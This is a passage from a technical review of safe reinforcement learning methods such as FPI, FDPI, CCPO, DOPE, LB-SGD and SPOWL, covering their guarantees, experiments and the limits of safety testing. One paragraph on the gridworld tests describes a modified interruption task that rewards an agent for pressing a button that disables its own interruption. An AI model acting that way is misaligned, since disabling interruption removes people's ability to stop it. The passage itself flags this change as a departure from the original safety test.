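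FPI-SAC was the only algorithm with no violations on any task, and its returns were close to the planner's. The limits mattered, since a planner that ignored them broke them in 17% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task.

The margin over SAC-Lagrangian is narrow, however. SAC-Lagrangian also had no violations on three of the four tasks and scored slightly higher on lane keeping. The percentages are consistent with grids of only 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states. If those were the sizes, SAC-Lagrangian's 8.9% on the quadrotor comes from four episodes out of 45, and CPO's 4.2% on car following comes from a single starting state.

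The two results of 100% look like failed training runs, because CPO on lane keeping and PPO-Lagrangian on the quadrotor both scored far below a random policy and so had not learned the task. The baselines were therefore unreliable in these settings, but these runs are little evidence of how a working CPO or PPO-Lagrangian policy would trade reward against safety.

Plots show FPI-SAC's learned region growing towards the maximum feasible region on all four tasks. This agrees with the theory, although the region could have shrunk temporarily between the few snapshots plotted.

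The same paper also reports results on Safety Gym's Goal and Push tasks with the Point and Car robots. Over three training runs per task, FPI-SAC's violations were near zero, but not zero. Its return was comparable to or higher than that of the other algorithms. CPO was highly unsafe on every task except Car Push, and SAC-Lagrangian was highly unsafe on both Point tasks.

### The gridworld tests

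A tabular version of FPI is closer to the exact algorithm. It keeps one table for reward and another for cost, removes the actions that the cost table marks as infeasible, and takes the remaining action with the highest reward value. Yang, Zheng and colleagues ran it five times on each of four small gridworlds, and it quickly reached zero violations and the optimal return on all four. A Lagrangian version was slower and oscillated, because its multiplier had to grow until the penalty for an unsafe action outweighed the reward.

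The four tasks are adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). One change, to the interruption task, reverses which behaviour counts as safe. In the original, an agent on its way to a goal crosses a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The task tests whether an agent interferes with people's ability to shut it down, so the safe agent leaves the button alone and is sometimes stopped.

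In FPI's version, an interruption counts as a violation, so the agent should press the button and then walk to the goal. A perfect score therefore requires the behaviour that Leike and colleagues treat as unsafe. The task is still a fair test of how quickly an algorithm learns to satisfy a given constraint, but the result is not evidence that FPI makes agents safely interruptible.

The other three constraints match the original idea of safe behaviour. The agent must not push a box into a corner, take a shortcut that a supervisor punishes only half the time, or collect reward by moving back and forth over a checkpoint. But Leike and colleagues left these criteria out of the agent's reward to test whether an agent would behave well when its designer had omitted something. FPI receives the missing criterion as a cost, so it starts with information that agents in the original tasks don't have.

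### Why safer policies can be harder to train

Later tests by the same group on robot tasks were less favourable to FPI. Yang, Teh and colleagues trained a variant called SAC-FPI, without the barrier, and found that its cost still spiked at the end of training. In nearly all of their environments, violations made up less than 1% of its stored experience. They argue that this shortage caused the spikes, through what they call the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it collects fewer violations, so G becomes less accurate and the policy starts to make unsafe choices again.

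Their first theorem concerns the error in estimating F at one state. Suppose the policy runs K times from state x, and the estimate is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of N. The expected error, as a fraction of F, is then at most

|ln γ|σ/√K + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ.

The bound grows if violations come later on average or if their timing varies more. A second theorem states that σ² is at least as large for a safer policy, meaning one less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step.

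A robot that starts ten steps from a hazard illustrates the effect. At each time step, it moves one step closer with probability q and one step away otherwise. The figures below use γ = 0.99 and K = 100.

| q | Mean steps to violation | Standard deviation | Bound on relative error | Actual relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.35% | 0.26% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 24% | 2.7% |

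The safer policy makes F harder to estimate, but the actual error grows about tenfold while the bound grows nearly seventyfold. As the algorithm collects more runs, the actual error tends to zero, but the second term of the bound stays the same. (The paper's version of this example multiplies the variance by the square of the distance. Because the ten stages are independent, the correct factor is the distance itself, which the table uses.)

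The theorems rely on assumptions that exclude most nearly safe policies. N must have a finite mean, so the theorems do not apply to a state from which the policy has any chance of never violating the limit. The second theorem also requires that both policies move closer to a violation with probability at least one half, and that the distance to a violation changes by a bounded amount per step. Far from a violation, the time to cover the first stretch must be only weakly correlated with the time to cover the rest.

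The proof of the second theorem also has a gap. It changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the variance of N stays the same in all other states. But the variance in another state can change too if a path from that state passes through the changed one.

Most importantly, the theorems assume that K is fixed. In practice, a safer policy visits dangerous states less often, so fewer samples come from those states. This simpler effect, which the bound leaves out, may account for much of the problem.

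Direct measurements are stronger evidence for the paradox than the theorems. Yang, Teh and colleagues compared G with the true outcomes on 100,000 states in each of four tasks. SAC-FPI's errors were widely spread, but they clustered tightly around zero when the researchers added more violations to the training data.

### A second policy that seeks violations

The additional violations came from feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), which trains a second policy to break the limit. This dual policy maximises the output of its own feasibility network, so it learns to reach a violation as soon as possible. When more than 95% of recent samples count as feasible, the dual policy starts to collect half of the data, while the total amount stays the same. In plots of the robots' paths, the original policy steers around hazards and the dual policy goes through them.

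Data from the dual policy would bias the original policy's networks, because the two policies visit different states. FDPI therefore gives each sample a weight equal to the product of

π(u|x)/π_d(u|x)

over all steps of the episode so far, where π_d is the dual policy. These products can shrink very quickly. If every action is only 10% less likely under the original policy, the weight after 100 steps is below 0.00003, and the sample hardly affects training.

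To slow this collapse, FDPI limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, in both directions, to 5 on average, using multipliers and dual ascent. But an average divergence of 5 still allows each step to multiply the weight by a typical factor of e^(−5), or about 0.007. The limit alone cannot keep the weights usable over a long episode, so the method works only if the two policies usually stay much closer.

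Yang, Teh and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 2 million steps per task. The cost limit was zero for every algorithm. Averaged over the tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost, and FDPI and SAC-FPI had the highest returns, which were almost equal. The table gives the return for six tasks, with the average number of unsafe steps per episode in brackets. DSAC-T is a newer variant of SAC, used here with a fixed penalty of 1 for each violation.

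| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | DSAC-T with penalty | SAC-FPI | SAC-FDPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 14.7 (0.09) | 24.7 (0.58) | 26.5 (0.61) | 25.8 (0.09) |
| Point Push | 14.5 (2.27) | 21.1 (0.38) | 19.1 (0.78) | 22.7 (0.44) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2784 (0.00) | 2761 (0.00) | 2809 (0.00) | 2832 (0.00) |
| Walker2d velocity | 2681 (0.00) | 2752 (0.01) | 2787 (0.01) | 2620 (0.00) |
| Humanoid velocity | 5213 (0.10) | 5229 (0.05) | 5351 (0.09) | 5270 (0.01) |
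| SafetyHopper | 1585 (84.39) | 3122 (6.70) | 2948 (2.23) | 3119 (0.33) |

FDPI's costs on these tasks are far below the usual limit of 25. On Point Goal, its return was about the same as that of SAC with SGPC, which had 12.6 unsafe steps per episode, although the two experiments used different code and training lengths. Even so, 0.09 unsafe steps per episode is nine unsafe steps per hundred episodes, and a hard state constraint allows none.

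The clearest evidence for the dual policy is the comparison with SAC-FPI, which is the same algorithm without it. Adding the dual policy cut the cost by a factor of about seven on Point Goal and SafetyHopper. On Point Push the cost fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the standard deviations were 0.52 and 0.67, so five runs are too few to tell whether that improvement is real.

The fixed penalty did surprisingly well, with a cost no higher than SAC-FPI's on five of the six tasks, although SAC-FPI earned more reward on four of those five. Because DSAC-T also differs from SAC-FPI in its underlying algorithm, the table is not enough to tell how much of the cost and reward results comes from constraint handling. A fairer test would add the same penalty to plain SAC.

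FDPI keeps the threshold of 0.1 but discounts costs by 0.97 per step, so a state counts as feasible if its first violation is at least 76 steps away. On eight tasks, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the average return from 88% to 96% of unconstrained PPO's, and the average cost from almost zero to 1% of PPO's. The threshold therefore works like a small safety budget, although the designer cannot set it as a number of violations.

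Performance also depended on how far the dual policy was allowed to diverge. Raising the divergence limit from 5 to 10 increased the average cost from 0.3% to 6% of PPO's and reduced the return on Car Push almost to zero. Letting the dual policy take over when only half of recent samples were feasible also raised the cost. Yang, Teh and colleagues acknowledge that the method is confined to simulators because it deliberately violates constraints.

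### Safe until the goal

Exact FPI requires a policy to stay safe for ever. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, relax this for tasks with a goal, where the policy only has to stay within the limits until it gets there. They also discard states that are safe but lead nowhere, such as a car that stays parked far from its destination. Their feasible reachable function reverses the sign used so far, so that positive values are good:

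- γ^N if the policy reaches the goal after N steps without a violation;
- −γ^N if it breaks the limit first, after N steps;
- 0 if it never does either.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the small car's goal is to park at the wall, in state (0, 0). Under full braking, the function is 0.9³ = 0.729 at (3, 3) and −0.81 at (2, 3). For a car that stays parked at (10, 0), it is 0.

The goal must include only states from which the car can stay safe, because the function does not account for what happens after the car reaches the goal. If any state with a gap of zero counts as the goal, a car at (3, 3) can hold its speed and reach (0, 3) in one step, for a value of 0.9. Braking takes two steps to close the gap and gives only 0.81. The function therefore assigns a higher value to holding speed, although the car hits the wall immediately afterwards.

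One of FPI's simplest proofs also no longer works for this method. In FPI, a policy that stays inside the old feasible region is automatically safe, but here a policy can stay inside it without ever reaching the goal, for example by circling between two states that give a high reward. Those states would then drop out of the region. Qin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a policy improvement never lengthens the path to the goal. They still assume deterministic dynamics.

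In their tests, the new method converged about three times as fast as FPI-SAC on four Safety Gym tasks. On Point Goal it took 1.1 million iterations, compared with 2.2 million for SAC-Lagrangian and 3.2 million for FPI-SAC. (The table does not state its unit, but millions of iterations fits the training curves.) SAC-Lagrangian needed fewer iterations than FPI-SAC on three of the four tasks, which weakens the claim that FPI converges faster than Lagrangian methods, at least for the neural versions.

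In the car-following task, the new method identified a feasible region after 5,000 iterations, while FPI-SAC had none until 75,000. The starting values may explain part of this gap. An untrained network with outputs between 0 and 1 typically starts near 0.5, and these tests required FPI-SAC's estimate to fall to 0.05. At γ = 0.99, each exact pass lowers the value of a safe state by only 1%, so this takes about 230 passes. The new function can start near zero, and any positive value counts as success. It also requires the designer to define a goal, which FPI-SAC does not. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that for tasks with no natural goal, such as car following, performance depends on how well the designer defines one.

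### Learning from a fixed dataset

All the algorithms above collect new data as the policy changes, but FISOR, introduced by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, learns entirely from recorded data. It first uses a reachability function to estimate the largest feasible region that the data support. It then trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to high-reward actions in feasible states and to low-risk actions in infeasible ones.

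FISOR estimates the feasible region before it trains the policy, so it does not need FPI's alternating rounds. It also does not need a known model, but it can evaluate only actions that resemble those in the data. If no recorded driver braked hard from a certain state, FISOR cannot reliably learn that braking would have kept the car safe. In the published comparisons, it met the cost limit on every task, but the limit was a small positive number and so allowed some violations.

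Yujie Yang and Shengbo Eben Li both co-authored the papers on FPI, FDPI, feasible reachable policy iteration and FISOR, so the later papers are not independent replications of FPI, even where they rerun it. Independent replication matters because the variants differ in details such as the barrier, the threshold and the cost discount. Some printed formulas also cannot match the code that produced the results. For example, the loss in *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* takes the logarithm of a network output that can be negative.

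### Improving reward and safety in the same step

Hao and colleagues, at Shandong University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, built another algorithm, cone-constrained policy optimisation (CCPO), on the same foundations. CCPO relaxes FPI's assumption that each state's action can change separately, and its guarantees apply to updates of a policy's shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network.

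CCPO replaces the CDF's violation flag with a graded signal s(x), which is zero in safe states and approaches 1 as the violation gets worse. The recursion is otherwise the same:

F^π(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x))F^π(x′).

This helps in states where a violation is unavoidable and the CDF does not favour braking over accelerating, such as gap 0 and speed 2 for the small car. With s = 1 − e^(−h), the immediate signal is 0.63 after braking and 0.95 after accelerating, which favours braking.

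At each update, CCPO computes one gradient that increases reward and another that reduces risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the component that opposes the other, then combines what remains. Suppose the reward gradient is (10, 0) and the risk-reducing gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (9.4, 0.8), increases risk because the reward gradient is much longer. CCPO's rule gives approximately (0.58, 1.16), which increases reward and reduces risk.

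Hao and colleagues prove that such a step raises the return and lowers the risk if the gradients are exact, both objectives are smooth and the step is small enough. They also prove that the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk within a finite number of updates. The second result assumes that the risk gradient stays large whenever the risk is well above its minimum. This condition can hold for finite problems with tabular policies, but it isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

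CCPO covers shared parameters by weakening the safety guarantee. The guarantee concerns risk averaged over starting states, so an update can make one state less safe if it makes others safer, which exact FPI never allows. The dynamics in the theory are still deterministic, although the policy may choose actions at random.

On an emergency-braking problem, CCPO avoided violations from every state tested and came within 1.05% of the optimal return on average. It also had low violation rates on four nonlinear control tasks. These results come from outside the group that developed FPI, but they are for CCPO's own update rule, so they do not replicate the FPI-SAC results.

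## Violations during training

A safe reinforcement learning algorithm may guarantee a safe final policy, a bounded number of violations during training, or no violations at all.

In much of the theory, a "violation" is an episode whose expected cost exceeds the budget b, not an unsafe step. With the usual Safety Gym budget of 25, an algorithm with "zero violation" may average 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout training. Only a guarantee that a hard state constraint holds rules out unsafe steps.

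### What Lagrangian methods, CPO and FPI promise

Standard proofs for Lagrangian methods bound the excess cost averaged over all the policies tried during training. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, object that any single policy may still exceed the cost budget. Regularised methods such as Ding and colleagues' give guarantees for the last policy, but not for the ones before it. Dual ascent bounds the number of violations in one special case, where the budget is zero, there are finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm finds the exact best response to each λ.

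CPO aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Its bound allows the policy to exceed the budget by some amount at each update. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the bound also relies on exact gradients. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can only estimate these gradients.

Exact FPI gives the strongest guarantee. Each of its policies is safe from every state in the first feasible region, X_0, so a car that always started there would never violate the limit, whichever round's policy it used. But exact FPI needs a perfect model, and with a perfect model, training can finish before the car moves. FPI-SAC learns from samples instead and does not have this guarantee. Yang, Teh and colleagues classify FDPI and the algorithms they compared it with, including CPO, Lagrangian methods and SAC-FPI, as methods designed only to make the final policy safe.

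### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one leading to a corridor and the other to a staircase, where it will fall. If it chooses the left door with probability p, it falls with probability p when the stairs are on the left and 1 − p when they are on the right. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no learning rule can make the first attempt safe in both cases.

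An agent could avoid violations during training by staying in a state it knows is safe, but then it would never learn how to complete its task. To explore safely, it needs further information, such as a model of the environment or knowledge that safety changes smoothly between nearby states. Smoothness lets the agent detect danger before it violates a constraint.

An average budget offers another way out. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each costing at most 1, and the budget is 5. The robot knows a baseline policy with an expected cost of 1. If it tries a completely unknown policy with probability q and otherwise follows the baseline, its expected cost is at most

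(1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q.

It can therefore try anything in four episodes out of nine and stay within budget, even if every step of those episodes is unsafe. With a budget of zero, q must also be zero. So a known safe policy is enough for learning under an average budget with some slack, but a hard state constraint requires more knowledge.

### Learning from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, an algorithm that uses this slack. It applies to problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent initially doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it does know a safe baseline policy and that policy's expected cost, b₀, which must be below b.

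Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the unknown quantities from past visits. If it has tried an action in a state n times, the uncertainty is w = √(Z/n), where Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. It then makes two adjustments:

- It raises the estimated cost by (1 + HS)w, so that the expected cost it calculates for a policy is very unlikely to be too low.
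- It raises the estimated reward by a larger multiple of w, so that unfamiliar actions look attractive.

The agent follows the baseline policy until that policy's adjusted cost falls below (b + b₀)/2. After that, it uses a linear programme to find the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is at most b. As the agent gathers data, w shrinks and more policies meet this limit.

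With a chosen probability such as 99%, every policy in the whole of training has a true expected cost within budget. The price is regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy within budget. Over K episodes, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, regret is at most

(H³/(b − b₀)) √(S³AK).

The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. A baseline close to the budget leaves less slack for exploration and makes the bound larger.

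Liu and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, which also has zero violation but is given the transition probabilities and learns only the rewards and costs. C-UCRL's regret over T steps grows as T^(3/4), so halving its average regret per step takes sixteen times as many steps.

In practice, OptPess-LP can follow its baseline policy for a very long time. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a media player with a buffer of 0 to 20 packets. The player chooses fast or slow service at each of 10 steps and may use fast service at most 5 times on average. The baseline policy uses it once on average.

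With 100 million planned episodes and an allowed failure probability of 1%, the total cost adjustment after k episodes would be roughly 12,500/√k, even if the baseline always took the same action in the same state at each step. The agent may not try anything other than the baseline until the adjustment falls below 2, which takes about 39 million episodes.

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE, uses narrower error margins for transitions that never seem to happen. The buffer can change by at most one packet per step, so most of its 21 states cannot come next. A similar calculation for DOPE gives about 310,000 episodes. DOPE also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data, which further encourages exploration. Its regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

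In simulations averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP both kept the expected cost within budget, while an algorithm without the cost adjustment exceeded it substantially. DOPE soon began to improve on its baseline, but OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a nearly constant rate. Starting from a less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's regret slightly. DOPE keeps separate counts for every state and action, so it does not extend directly to a robot with continuous states. Bura and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

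### A bounded total when no safe policy is known

Liu and colleagues propose a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for cases where the designer knows that some policy has cost b₀ but not which one. It uses dual ascent and, in episode k, tightens the budget from b to b − ε_k, where the safety margin ε_k shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The tighter budget makes the multiplier rise faster, and later episodes that stay under budget offset early violations.

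The total violation then stays below a constant, however long training lasts. Earlier algorithms of this kind had a bound that grew as √K. But episodes below the constraint limit offset those above it in the total, so bounding the total doesn't limit the number of episodes that exceed the limit.

The constant can also be very large. Its main term, again without constants and logarithms, is H⁵S³A/(b − b₀)², which is about 116 million units of cost for the media player. No episode can exceed the budget by more than 5 units, so the bound is uninformative for the first 23 million episodes.

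### Log-barrier policy gradients

Ni and Kamgarpour's result covers policies with adjustable parameters, including some neural networks, and doesn't require a table of states. Their method uses the same objective as IPO, which is the reward plus a logarithmic barrier at the budget.

IPO takes steps of a fixed size, so one step can jump over the barrier. LB-SGD, the algorithm that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse, estimates the slack, b − J_c(π), after each batch of episodes. It then shortens its step so that, even allowing for errors in the estimates, the new policy should stay within budget.

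Estimating the slack takes more runs as a policy gets closer to the limit. In the two-route problem with a budget of 0.25, a policy that takes the fast route with probability 0.1 has a slack of 0.15, and estimating that slack to within half its value, at two standard errors, takes about 64 runs. With probability 0.24 the slack is only 0.01, and the same relative accuracy takes about 29,000 runs. The number of episodes that LB-SGD needs for its gradient rises even faster, with the inverse fourth power of the slack, so halving the slack multiplies the number by sixteen.

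The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The designer knows a starting policy that is strictly within budget.
- Near the limit, some small change in the parameters always increases the slack at a minimum rate. Without this condition, the policy can drift so close to the limit that the required number of samples becomes impractical.
- The policy keeps exploring. Common policies that assign a probability to each action fail this condition as they approach always choosing the same action.
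- The policy class is rich enough to come close to the best policy. Any shortfall adds an error that more data cannot remove.

With high probability, every policy during training is then within budget. After roughly ε⁻⁶ samples, the last policy's reward is within about ε of the best, apart from the error due to the policy class. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this rate with those of other policy-gradient algorithms. In the table, RPG-PD is Ding and colleagues' regularised method, and a "free simulator" can start from any state and action.

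| Algorithm | Guarantee on expected cost | Samples | Increase needed to halve ε | Free simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | average excess at most ε | ε⁻² | 4 times | yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | no average excess | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times | no |
| LB-SGD | every policy within budget | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times | no |
| RPG-PD | last policy within budget | ε⁻¹⁴ | 16,384 times | yes |

The algorithms assume different kinds of policy, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the additional factor of ε⁻² (100 at ε = 0.1) over C-NPG-PDA to safe exploration.

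With one constraint, the full bound contains a factor of (1 − γ)⁻²² as well as the ε⁻⁶. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10⁴⁴, so the bound is more data than any robot could collect. The bound describes a worst case, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice, but an engineer cannot use the bound to plan a training run.

In a small gridworld, LB-SGD stayed within the safety limit without manual tuning of its step size. IPO and RPG-PD did too, but only after the researchers had tuned their step sizes by hand. On a physical robot, tuning the step size by trial and error could itself cause the violations that the method is supposed to prevent.

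### Keeping the limit at every step

In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) replace the average budget with a limit on every transition. Each transition from a state x to a next state x′ has a safety value that must never exceed a fixed threshold. The agent doesn't know these values in advance but gets a noisy measurement after each transition.

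The LSVI-NEW algorithm infers the safety of untried actions from similar ones it has tried. Suppose a robot's safety value at speed v is 0.2 + θv and must not exceed 1. The value at rest is known, and θ is known to be at most 0.4, so any speed up to 2 is certainly safe. The robot drives at speed 2 and measures a safety value of 0.6, give or take 0.1. θ is therefore at most 0.25, and speeds up to 3.2 are also safe. If θ is really 0.2, repeated measurements bring the permitted speed closer to the true limit of 4.

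The measurements must show how close the robot is to the limit. If the robot received only a violation flag, driving safely at speed 2 would show only that θ is at most 0.4, which it already knew. An algorithm that learns the CDF from violation flags has the same problem, because it can't learn without violations.

An action that is safe now may lead to a state with no safe action. LSVI-NEW therefore works backwards from the last step of the episode. It permits an action only if the cautious estimate is below the threshold for every possible next state and each of those states has a permitted action. This resembles FPI's requirement that F(x′) ≤ 0, but LSVI-NEW uses estimated limits and a fixed number of steps.

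The agent needs considerable prior knowledge. It must know a safe route through the episode and the safety values along it, or the first episode could violate the limit. It must also know which states can follow each action, though not their probabilities. If it overlooks an unsafe state that an action can lead to, it will eventually enter that state, and if it wrongly counts an unsafe state as possible, it may never try the best action.

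The remaining assumptions concern smoothness. Transition probabilities and safety values must be linear functions of d known features. The available actions must include intermediate steps between the known safe action and any other, which is true of speeds but not of the two doors. Similar safe choices must have similar rewards and similar consequences later in the episode.

Under these assumptions, LSVI-NEW respects the threshold at every step of every episode with high probability. Its regret grows as

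dH³√(dK)/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest safety margin anywhere along the known route, reduced by an allowance for differences between possible next states. Shi and colleagues also prove that, over enough episodes, every safe algorithm must have a regret of at least H/(24Δ²) in some problems. Halving the margin makes this unavoidable loss four times as large. A safe but barely adequate starting route therefore makes learning slower for any algorithm, not just for theirs.

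Among these learning results, only this guarantee rules out individual unsafe steps. Like exact feasibility, it cannot be achieved if noise can move the robot from any state to any other, even rarely.

### Learned world models

A robot without a model can learn one and do much of its trial and error in it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which takes this approach. Neural networks compress each observation into a short list of numbers, then predict how that list will change and what reward and cost will follow. The agent can then test a sequence of actions in the model before it moves.

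SPOWL chooses each action in three stages.

1. A policy trained with an augmented Lagrangian proposes several sequences of actions, and the model predicts their average reward and cost.
2. A planner searches for sequences with at least that reward and at most that cost.
3. The agent carries out the planned action only if its critics rate it no worse than the policy's own action on both reward and cost. Otherwise it follows the policy.

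The cost threshold in the planner therefore adapts to the current policy. Latyshev and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold cannot suit both an untrained agent and a skilled one. But because the threshold is relative to the policy's own predicted cost, it does not keep an untrained agent safe. If the policy's sequences have a predicted cost of 20, a plan with a predicted cost of 19 meets the threshold. The predictions are also unreliable early in training, because the networks have been trained on little data.

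Simulating collisions in a model does no damage, but the model has to learn from real experience what a collision looks like. Latyshev and colleagues call this a fundamental conflict, because the agent must visit potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but can avoid all such states only if it knows in advance where they are. Like most CMDP methods, SPOWL accepts some violations during training.

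The SPOWL paper reports near-zero violations across a range of simulated control tasks, but the method has no theorem that limits violations during learning. The paper measures safety during training by the cost rate, as in the original Safety Gym experiments, and even a very low rate can add up to many unsafe steps in a long run.

### Simulators and physical robots

FDPI would be a poor choice for a physical robot because its second policy seeks out violations. FDPI could store all 2 million training steps, and in most tasks the second policy raised the share of violations among the stored steps about tenfold. An increase from 0.5% to 5%, for example, would mean 100,000 unsafe steps instead of 10,000.

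Yang, Teh and colleagues accept this because they intend FDPI only for training in a simulator. Engineers then deploy only the finished policy, so earlier policies never control a real machine. They distinguish this from training a robot while it works, which requires every policy along the way to be safe.

For a robot that learns while it works, they suggest alternating between a model and the real system. The algorithm finds a policy that is safe in the current model, the robot uses that policy to collect real data, and the data improve the model. The algorithm may violate constraints as often as it needs to in the model, but must never do so on the real system. FDPI could find the policy, but another method would have to ensure that it is still safe when the model is wrong.

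Ni and Kamgarpour group Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 algorithm with other methods based on Gaussian processes or Lyapunov functions. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives an error margin for each prediction, assuming the function has a certain smoothness. The methods in this group can keep exploration safe with high probability, but Ni and Kamgarpour note that they do not guarantee how well the learned policy performs.

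The experiments with DOPE, LB-SGD, SPOWL and FDPI were all run in simulation, so they do not show how these algorithms would perform with worn brakes, delayed sensors or a starting policy less safe than its designer believes.

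## After training: what can be claimed for a deployed controller

Evidence that a finished policy is safe usually comes from a limited number of test runs. FPI-SAC had no violations on four control tasks, but it was probably tested on grids of only 24, 23, 23 and 15 starting states, with one episode per state. These sizes are inferred from the failure rates that Yang and colleagues published for the other algorithms, and the standard deviations support the inference. On the quadrotor, for example, SAC-Lagrangian's failure rate was 8.89% with a standard deviation of 3.85, as would result if three policies failed from one, one and two of 15 starting states.

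### What zero violations can establish

If a policy fails from a fraction p of all starting states, the probability of seeing no failures in n random starts is (1 − p)^n. This probability is still 5% when p is 12% with 24 starts, or 18% with 15 starts. Combining the starts from the three training runs doesn't help, because each run produced a different policy and an engineer deploys only one. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails from fewer than 1 in 10,000 states, she would need about 30,000 random starts without a failure.

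Even the 12% figure does not strictly apply, because the test points came from a grid rather than a random sample. The tests do not show what happens between those points. The quadrotor has six state variables, so even two values of each would give 64 combinations. A grid of 15 points must have held some variables fixed or lost most of its points because they were infeasible.

With further knowledge about the system, a test run from one start can also show that nearby starts are safe. Suppose an engineer can prove that each metre the start moves changes the smallest clearance in an episode by at most 2 metres. A test run that stayed 3 metres clear of every obstacle then shows that all starts within 1.5 metres are also safe. But a policy that maximises reward tends to leave little clearance. The small braking car's best policy stops exactly at the wall, so its clearance is zero and a test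 run with it covers no other start.

Larger tests have a different weakness, because their trials may not be independent. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) compares several policies on 10,240 simulated flights between obstacles. One policy, trained with a fixed penalty for coming too close, had no collisions. If the flights were independent, its failure rate would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. However, the flights used only 64 obstacle layouts, each flown 160 times. If collisions depend mainly on the layout, 64 layouts without a collision are compatible with failure in up to 4.6% of layouts at the same confidence level.

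All of those layouts also had four obstacles. Tan and colleagues then doubled the number and reduced the minimum space between obstacles from 1.4 to 0.5 metres. The penalty-trained policy reached its goal in only 58.3% of flights, and in the worst 5% it went at least 38 cm into an obstacle. Their own policy, trained with a multiplier, reached the goal in 99.0% of flights, but in its worst 5% it still went at least 19 cm into an obstacle. Reaching the goal is weak evidence of safety here, because in the original test a policy trained with λ fixed at 4 reached the goal every time and collided in 99% of flights.

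### How a policy leaves its feasible region

The small braking car shows how a policy can fail after passing its tests. Suppose the policy always chooses the highest speed that keeps the next state feasible, as the final FPI policy does. In state (g, v), the car needs a gap of at least v(v−1)/2.

| What goes wrong | True state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network counts (2, 3) as feasible | (5, 3) | the car holds its speed, enters (2, 3) and crashes |
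| Worn brakes work only on every second attempt, starting with the second | (3, 3) | stopping takes 9 units of distance instead of 3 |
| A push adds 1 to the speed | (1, 2) | the car is now at (1, 3), where it needs a gap of 3 |
| The sensor reads the gap as one unit too long | (5, 3) | the policy responds to (6, 3), holds its speed and enters (2, 3) |
| Someone starts the car outside the region | (2, 3) | no action prevents the collision |

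The sensor error matters because the policy leaves no margin. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows more generally that optimal solutions to safe reinforcement learning problems are vulnerable to an adversary who alters the observations. According to the paper, robust training methods from ordinary reinforcement learning may not carry over, because they do not account for constraint violations. In the car example, the false reading increases the immediate reward, since holding speed earns 3 and braking earns 2, so an engineer who monitored only the reward would see an improvement just before the crash.

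An adversary picks the most damaging error, so ordinary sensor noise should do less harm on average, but a badly calibrated sensor produces the same error at every step. The simplest defence is to subtract a safety margin from every reading. With a margin of one unit, the car stays safe despite the error in the table, but stops one unit short of the wall when the sensor is correct. If the dynamics are uncertain, the designer can train against the worst case within a stated range, as in rectified robust policy optimisation. The guarantee then depends on whether the real brakes fall within that range.

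Tan and colleagues tested the effect of a modest change in dynamics by moving their policy, without further training, from its training simulator to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with a separate flight controller. Over 100 flights, the average of each flight's deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. They suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate. Enlarging them by 10 cm would have covered the worst flight, but it would also narrow a 1-metre corridor to 80 cm.

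### Proving that a region is safe

Formal verification replaces test points with a proof that covers every state in a region. The proof usually concerns a barrier function B, which is zero or less in the states that the designer claims are safe. In continuous time, a verifier has to establish two conditions:

- B(x) is positive in every state that breaks the limit.
- Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, some available action keeps the rate of change of B at or below −αB(x), where α is a positive constant.

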